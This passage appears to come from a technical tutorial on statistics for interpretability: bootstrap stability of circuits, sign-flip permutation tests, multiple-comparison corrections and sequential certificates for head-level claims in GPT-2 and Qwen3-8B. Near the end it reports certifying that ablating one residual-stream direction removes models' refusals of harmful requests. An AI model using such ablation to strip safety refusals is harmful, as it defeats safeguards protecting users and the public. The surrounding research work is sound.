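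Méloux and colleagues trace the instability partly to variation in an edge's exact effect across prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of this effect was often about half its mean. Averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce the standard error to 5% of the mean, but two edges whose averages differ by 3% can still swap ranks, and if the cutoff falls between them, the circuit changes. The gradient-based estimates varied more, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean.

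They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap between at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. For a top-ten list, this means about nine shared heads. Frank's DLA list falls short at 0.66, even though he compared each resample with the full sample, which is the easier test. The threshold is harder to meet for edges than for heads, because two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently.

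Drawing separate prompt sets from a large pool avoids most reuse of prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) took four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. Even if they drew each set independently, two sets would share only about a tenth of their prompts.

They tested two gradient methods that move in small steps from the counterfactual prompt to the base prompt. The older method, EAP-IG, multiplies an edge's average gradient by the total change in its activation. Their own method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's did, so some of the apparent instability comes from the scoring method and would remain even with better prompts.

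### Topics, templates and seeds

The bootstrap treats the pairs as independent, but pairs that share a template or topic tend to give similar scores. If $n$ pairs fall into groups of $m$, and scores within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the average is only as precise as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent pairs. Frank's 120 political questions cover 15 topics, an average of eight each. With a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth only about 39 independent pairs, and an ordinary bootstrap interval would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.8.

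The remedy is to resample whole topics, keeping all the pairs within each one. For example, eight of the nine refusals that Frank counted in Qwen3-8B were answers to questions about Tiananmen. Resampling individual pairs would leave out all eight questions in about one of every 4,000 resamples. Resampling topics would leave them out in 36% of resamples, so the results would show how much a conclusion about refusal depends on that one topic. Fifteen topics are still few, so it is also worth recomputing the ranking leaving out one topic at a time.

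Resampling can't represent topics or templates that aren't in the data. MLP layers supplied about 23% of the direct attribution on Frank's 120 varied pairs, but about 61% on prompts concentrated on a single topic. Someone with only the varied pairs could have reported a narrow interval around 23%, which would have been far too low for the single-topic prompts.

Wu and colleagues found a more extreme case in GPT-2 small when they identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in many templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. In two non-sparse models trained on code, the average overlap between templates was 0.37 to 0.42 on two tasks, so two circuits of equal size would share a little over half their edges. Averaging over mixed templates can therefore produce a circuit that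 the model doesn't use for any of them.

One transfer test shows that a circuit found on one prompt can make the wrong verb forms more probable than the right ones on another. The first prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", the second was "The teachers the parent", and their circuits had an overlap of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb forms 0.120 more probability than the wrong ones. This difference was 0.072 when only the second prompt's own circuit responded to the input, and −0.224 when only the first prompt's circuit did.

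Repeating an experiment with different random seeds doesn't necessarily test new prompts. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* reports head sets from five runs with different seeds. For three of the four orderings of the symbols, the prompts were the same in every run. Every run also selected the same heads, but this overlap of 1 shows only that the code is repeatable. The fourth ordering, which was random, produced new prompts in each run. The three head sets listed for it overlapped by 0.56 to 0.86, and five heads appeared in all three.

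The choice of answer tokens also affects which heads are selected. When the same study replaced the answer words "various" and "successful" with "yes" and "no" and selected the heads again, the overlap with the original sets averaged 0.61. With "cat" and "dog", the average overlap was 0.24.

Comparing head numbers between models trained from different seeds makes little sense, because training could have put the same function in any head of a layer. He and colleagues tested five such models on the indirect-object task. No two relied on the same pair of heads, but each model's pair had one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. Comparing layers and roles reveals a similarity that the Jaccard overlap would not show.

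Finally, a bootstrap repeats the same analysis every time, so it can't show how much the result depends on the choice of analysis. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, Méloux and colleagues changed how they combined scores across prompts and which replacement activations they used. On the greater-than task, the circuit went from 28 edges to 10, and only three edges were in both circuits.

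### Leaving out unstable components

Resampling can also help decide which components to keep. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p$, runs the circuit search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit if the search includes it in more than a proportion $\tau$ of runs, after allowing for sampling error. If the search excludes it that often, the method classifies it as outside the circuit, and otherwise it abstains.

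They prove that a decision to include or exclude a component would stay the same after any

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, their default for image models, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. Raising $p$ to 0.99 extends it to 59 changes, but each search would then see only about one of every 100 examples. With 120 pairs, that is hardly enough to rank anything.

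The guarantee is therefore much weaker than one that the circuit will hold on new prompts. Still, in GPT-2 small, dropping the unstable edges left stable circuits that matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 58% fewer edges on the indirect-object task, 38% fewer on a harder version of it, and 75% fewer on the greater-than task.

These accuracies come from running the circuit without the rest of the model, so they are evidence about whether the circuit is sufficient. When the method abstains on a component, it leaves open whether that component is necessary, so a researcher should test it before calling it unnecessary.

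### How many pairs a shortlist needs

The bootstrap estimates how much a list varies, while the sample-size bound from *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* gives conditions under which the list is almost certain to be right. With 1,152 heads and 120 pairs, 95% confidence requires a gap of about $0.85\nu$ at the cutoff, where $\nu$ is at least as large as the standard deviation of a head's score across pairs.

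Solving the bound for the number of pairs shows how many a gap of $g$ at the cutoff needs, with $K$ heads and an allowed failure probability of $\delta$:

$$n > \frac{8\,\nu^2\ln(2K/\delta)}{g^2}.$$

A gap of $0.5\nu$ requires about 340 pairs, $0.2\nu$ about 2,150, and $0.1\nu$ about 8,600. With 24 pairs, the gap must exceed $1.9\nu$. The number of heads matters much less because it appears inside a logarithm. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the required gap with 120 pairs is still about $0.76\nu$.

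The pairs must be independent, so copies of the same prompt add nothing. If Frank's 120 pairs are equivalent to only 39 independent ones, the required gap rises from $0.85\nu$ to about $1.5\nu$. The bound is also cautious because it guards against errors in all 1,152 heads at once. A list that fails to meet it may well be correct, so the bootstrap is usually more informative. The bound is more useful for planning. If the scores around the cutoff are close together, extending the shortlist past them takes much less work than collecting thousands of pairs.

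A DLA ranking can be stable across prompts and still leave out the component that matters most, because DLA measures only what each component contributes directly to the logits. In the trigger-and-carrier circuit, every resample would rank the carrier first and give the trigger a score of 0.

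## Testing whether an effect exceeds chance

Random differences between prompts put some components' scores above others, so a ranking will have a top ten even if none of the components has any effect. The bootstrap shows how much a ranking varies, while a permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce an effect as large as the measured one.

### The sign-flip test

The test's null hypothesis is that swapping the component has no systematic effect. The swap may still change the logit difference on each pair, but it is equally likely to raise or lower it. A loss of 0.4 on one pair could just as easily have been a gain of 0.4, so flipping the signs of the measured losses gives other results that are equally likely under the null hypothesis.

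Suppose that swapping a head on eight pairs lowers the logit difference by 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, an average of 0.35. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign signs to these numbers, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. Only the all-positive assignment has an average of 0.35 or more. The one-sided p-value is the proportion of assignments with an average at least as large as the observed one, which is 1/256, or about 0.004. If an increase in the logit difference would also have been reported as an effect, the test should also count the all-negative assignment, which doubles the p-value.

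The p-value depends on the sizes of the gains and losses as well as their signs. If the smallest loss had been a gain of 0.1, two assignments would have reached the observed average, giving a p-value of 0.008. If the largest loss had been a gain of 0.6, 22 assignments would have reached it, giving a p-value of 0.086.

The null hypothesis requires gains and losses of each size to be equally likely, so it can be false even when the average effect is zero. For example, a swap could lower the logit difference by 0.1 on 90% of prompts and raise it by 0.9 on the other 10%. Its average effect would be zero, but eight random pairs would all show a loss 43% of the time, giving a p-value of 1/256. With 120 pairs, the sample almost always includes some of the rare gains, so this matters much less.

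The test also treats the pairs as independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups related measurements into clusters and flips one sign per cluster. The same method works for prompts that share a topic.

### Random draws and the added one

With 120 pairs there are about 10³⁶ sign assignments, far too many to list. Researchers instead draw $B$ of them at random, count the number $b$ that match or exceed the observed result, and compute

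$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

The ones added in the formula count the observed assignment, which is also one of the possible assignments. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which this formula is exact, chiefly that the draws are distinct. Ten thousand draws from 10³⁶ possible assignments are almost certainly distinct.

Leaving out the ones can give a p-value of zero, which is impossible when every assignment is counted. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that this is most dangerous when researchers correct for many tests. The common Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so a p-value of zero stays zero.

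With B draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B+1), which is 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.0001 for 10,000. More draws take almost no time because they reuse the saved effects, but they can't make up for having too few pairs. In the example with eight pairs, about one draw in 256 reproduces the observed assignment, so the p-value settles near 0.004 however many draws there are.

### The test of L17.H17

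Frank ran a sign-flip test on the ten Qwen3-8B heads whose activations he had swapped. He scored each head $h$ by

$$T_h = [\overline{N}_h]_+\,[\overline{S}_h]_+,$$

where $\overline{N}_h$ and $\overline{S}_h$ are the head's average necessity and sufficiency over 120 pairs, and $[\;]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. A head gets a positive score only if both averages are positive.

In each of 10,000 draws, Frank gave every prompt pair one random sign and multiplied that pair's necessity and sufficiency by it for all ten heads. Both measurements use the same two prompts, so an unusual pair can raise or lower them together. If they always moved together, chance would make both averages positive in half of the draws. Using a separate sign for each measurement would reduce that to a quarter, so the null scores would be too low and the test too easy to pass.

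L17.H17 scored 69.6 times its average under the null hypothesis, and none of the null draws reached its score, so the p-value is about 0.0001. This is strong but not extraordinary evidence of a real effect. The ratio exaggerates its strength because the null score is zero whenever either average is negative, which lowers the null average. If necessity and sufficiency vary independently across pairs, the null average is roughly the product of their standard errors divided by 2π, so two averages each about 3.3 standard errors above zero would give a ratio of 69.6. If the two measurements are perfectly correlated, each average would have to be about 5.9 standard errors above zero to give the same ratio.

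L17.H17 also had the highest score of the ten heads, and the highest of ten scores is more likely to be large by chance than any single score. To correct for this, Frank recorded the highest of the ten scores in each draw. The observed score was 41.4 times the average of these maxima, and again no draw reached it. Using the maximum preserves the correlations between heads because all ten share the same signs. If several heads respond to the same odd prompts, there are effectively fewer than ten independent scores, so the correction is smaller.

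The correction covers only the ten heads that an earlier screen selected, and every null draw keeps the same ten. The test supports the claim that L17.H17 has a real effect, but it can't show how that head compares with the 1,142 that Frank never swapped.

The correction doesn't allow for the choice of score, either. Frank multiplied necessity and sufficiency for Qwen3-8B but added them when he ranked candidates in nine other models. Correcting for such choices can raise a p-value tenfold, as *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) shows. In that study, four heads of Google's Gemma 4 31B that had mattered in removal tests also ranked in the top 38 of 192 on a measure of text copying. The probability of this with random heads is 0.0013, but it rose to 0.0133 after correcting for the choice of the best result from three measures and three cut-offs. A tenfold increase would leave L17.H17's p-value at about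 0.001, so its effect would probably remain significant after a similar correction.

Because Frank's pairs share 15 topics, a stricter version of the test would assign one sign to each topic. That still leaves 32,768 possible assignments, enough for a very small p-value if the effect appears across topics.

A small effect can also have a small p-value, so the p-value alone doesn't show whether a head matters much. L17.H17 has a p-value of about 0.0001 and a necessity of 1.13% of the gap between the two prompts. A head with a tenth of that effect and the same variation between pairs would reach a similar p-value on 12,000 pairs, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs.

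### Testing all 1,152 heads

Testing all 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B at the 1% level would produce about 11.5 false positives if none had an effect. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.99¹¹⁵², or 99.999%.

Suppose instead that 20 heads have a real effect and the test detects 16 of them. The other 1,132 heads would add about 11 false positives, so about 41% of the heads on the list would have no real effect.

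*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.01 per head to find heads that attend to a prefix in the prompt. It does this to choose layers for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. A few false positives probably do little harm there, but the same threshold would be far too loose for claiming that a particular head is necessary.

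The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false positive below 5% by requiring each head's p-value to be at most 0.05/1,152, or about 0.00004. Frank's 10,000 draws were too few to produce a p-value that small, which takes at least 23,039. The test also needs at least 15 pairs, and with exactly 15, all of them must show a loss. With only eight pairs, four or five heads that do nothing would show a loss on every pair by chance.

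The maximum statistic is usually less strict than Bonferroni because it accounts for correlations between heads. But to use it across the whole model, a researcher must measure every head's effect, which takes a lot of compute with swaps and very little with direct logit attribution (DLA).

### DLA can pass the same test

The same sign-flip test works on DLA scores, by flipping the signs of the differences between the base and counterfactual prompts. The table shows the result for the earlier toy circuit in which a backup replaces whatever the carrier fails to write, assuming eight pairs that behave identically.

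| Component | DLA on each pair | p-value for DLA | Necessity on each pair | p-value for necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.004 |
| Carrier | 4 | 0.004 | 0 | 1 |

The DLA test detects the carrier but not the trigger, even though removing the carrier changes nothing and removing the trigger destroys the behaviour. Using more pairs would lower the carrier's DLA p-value but would not make the carrier any more necessary.

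The DLA scores of L9H6, a name mover head in GPT-2 small, would almost certainly pass a test for exceeding chance, yet swapping the head raises the logit difference on average.

A component that passes the DLA test reliably writes toward the answer, but the test provides no evidence of causal control.

### Nulls that rule out other explanations

Even for swaps, a sign-flip test can't distinguish a specific effect from general damage. Other nulls help to rule out this and other explanations.

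| What varies in the null | Explanation that a small p-value makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| Signs of the measured effects | The component has no consistent effect |
| Choice of component | Ordinary components at that depth have effects as large |
| Labels of the two conditions, with the search repeated | The search found its result in noise |
| Weights of the model | The method gives the same result in an untrained model |

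Comparing a component with randomly chosen ones is the most useful additional test of a claim that it is necessary. In Frank's comparison, intervening on L17.H17 lowered later heads' direct scores by 10.5%, against an average of 3.9% for ten random heads, a difference of about three standard deviations. But ranking a head against only ten controls can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 controls.

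Random components are also a good comparison on a task that wasn't used for selection. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* selected eight heads using only prompts made of symbols, then removed them while the model read 16 short reports and judged which of two states had more support. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The search never used these reports, so the choice of heads can't have been overfitted to them.

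*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) adds a control for the content of the patched activations. The usual donor prompt supplies activations that restore the behaviour. The control patches the same heads at the same positions, but its donor prompt follows the same rule with different tokens. Any restoration under this control can't depend on the particular tokens. The researchers credit the circuit only if patching it from the usual donor restores the behaviour more than this control does, and more than patching an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit.

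A component can outscore random ones without having the role researchers propose for it. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) reports four heads in GPT-2 small that seemed to detect repeated tokens. None of 10,000 random groups of four attended to repeats as selectively. Further controls then showed that one of the four, L3H0, attends strongly to all the earlier text, repeats included. Heads are also bound to outscore random groups if researchers choose them for a high score and then test that score on the same data.

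### Repeating the search in every draw

Researchers can account for the search by repeating it under the null hypothesis. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, the two conditions are prompts with many or few copies of the symbol B. In each of 99 trials, the code randomly swaps these labels within each matched pair, then repeats the attribution ranking, the single-head tests and the greedy search for a set. With the real labels, the chosen set scored 2.69 on a combined measure of removal and recovery. No trial scored as high, so the p-value is 0.01, the lowest that 99 trials allow.

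The test was possible only when the symbols were in random order. Each of the other three orderings produces only one distinct pair, and swapping the labels in one pair gives only two possible results.

This null is easy to beat because the combined score can't exceed the gap between the two conditions, and random labels nearly erase that gap. With 96 pairs and a real gap of about 3, random labels typically leave a gap of around 0.3, so a set of heads with half the observed score would almost certainly have passed too. The result makes it unlikely that the search was fitting noise, but the comparison with random heads is better evidence that the chosen heads matter more than others.

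### Random weights and random circuits

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar check for AI, running the same method on a network with the same architecture but random weights.

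Its examples use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 randomised versions of the network. Probes for parts of speech beat those trained on the randomised networks only at the middle layers. Much of the information was already in the word embeddings and remained after passing through random layers.

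A network with random weights is a useful null for checking whether a method finds structure that training didn't create. It is less useful for testing whether one head is necessary, because the network can't do the task, so intervening on a head can't impair its performance.

An earlier set of tests used random circuits for comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, examined six published circuits, which they defined as sets of connections between components. Their strictest tests had three requirements:

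- The circuit performs as well as the full model.
- Without the circuit, the remaining performance is unrelated to the original (a permutation test).
- The circuit has no superfluous connections.

The two circuits that programmers had built into artificial transformers met all three, but the indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small met none. Passing the permutation test only means that the test detected no relationship, which is more likely with less data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test would miss a real relationship.

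Shi and colleagues' more lenient test, partial necessity, compares removing the circuit with removing 100 random circuits of the same size. A circuit passes if its removal does more damage than at least 96 of them, which gives 95% confidence that it would beat 90% of such circuits. The indirect-object circuit passed. However, when Shi and colleagues used counterfactual activations as replacements, removing every connection in the model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found that swapping all 144 heads likewise did less damage than swapping 26.

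### Tests that allow early stopping

An ordinary test assumes that the researcher fixes the number of pairs in advance. Researchers often check partway through and stop once the results look good. With a 5% threshold, checking at five equally spaced points raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses tests that stay valid however often the researcher checks the results. They work like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The researcher starts with 1 unit of money, and if the null hypothesis is true, no bet has a positive expected profit. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, so the researcher can stop and reject the hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the money reaches 20.

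For example, suppose the null hypothesis is that swapping a set of heads changes the model's answer on at most 90% of pairs. A bet could multiply the money by 1.056 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure. The bet is fair if the true rate is exactly 90%, since 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 is 1 (up to rounding). Fifty-six successes in a row would be enough for the money to reach 20 times its starting value.

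Asiaee applied this method to sets of 3 to 13 heads in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small. Showing that each set recovers at least 90% of the logit difference on average took only 102 to 118 runs, and showing at least 95% took 357 to 1,545. These are sufficiency results. The method also limits each recovery score to between 0 and 1, which distorts the average little when recovery is around 96% but would inflate an effect as small as L17.H17's. For example, a head that recovers 10% on half the pairs and −10% on the others averages zero, but its average becomes 5% when negative scores are set to zero.

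### Certificates for circuit claims

He and colleagues use the same principle to certify claims that some set of at most $k$ heads is enough to carry an answer from one prompt to another. "Enough" means that swapping the set succeeds on more than a proportion $\tau$ of pairs. If the best set's true success rate is $\mu$, each intervention on it provides an average of

$$D = \mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}$$

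units of evidence. A certificate with error rate $\alpha$ needs at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ interventions on average. For a 90% threshold and a 5% error rate, that gives:

| True success rate | Minimum average number of interventions |
|---|---|
| 99% | 42 |
| 95% | 180 |
| 92% | 1,260 |
| 90.5% | 21,000 |

When a success rate is close to the threshold, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of samples needed to certify it. The smallest sufficient set in GPT-2 small succeeds on 90.5% of pairs, so certifying it at 90% takes many samples. The certificates that He and colleagues tested against known answers took 3.5 to 19 times the theoretical minimum number of samples.

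Judging the claim from an estimated success rate takes fewer runs but is much less reliable. When claims were false by half a percentage point, this method accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates accepted none of these claims in 3,600 trials.

He and colleagues then audited seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, recalling capitals and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each audit they registered the claims, the candidate sets and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. These certificates took 340,000 interventions in total, but finding and piloting the candidate sets had already taken 8 million interventions on saved activations.

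Each certificate has its own 5% error rate, so as many as 11 of the 220 claims could be false without violating the guarantee. The actual number is probably much lower, because every certified set also passed its threshold on a separate sample of at least 5,000 pairs.

All 220 claims are about sufficiency, not necessity. A further 118 certificates show that no smaller set is sufficient. These can require far more interventions than showing that a sufficient set exists, because they need evidence against every smaller set rather than one successful example. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

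He and colleagues also used the method to certify, in five models, that removing a single direction from the residual stream stops the model from refusing on more than 90% of harmful requests. Each certificate took 120 to 200 live requests. On a larger set of 572 harmful requests, the models refused 65% to 91% before the removal and at most 1.4% after it.

A researcher could certify a head's necessity in a similar way, counting a pair as a success when the swap lowers the logit difference. If the losses for the induction head L5H5 in GPT-2 small are normally distributed, then based on their mean and standard deviation, the swap lowers the logit difference on about 97.5% of sentences. Certifying a rate above 90% would then take at least 70 interventions on average.
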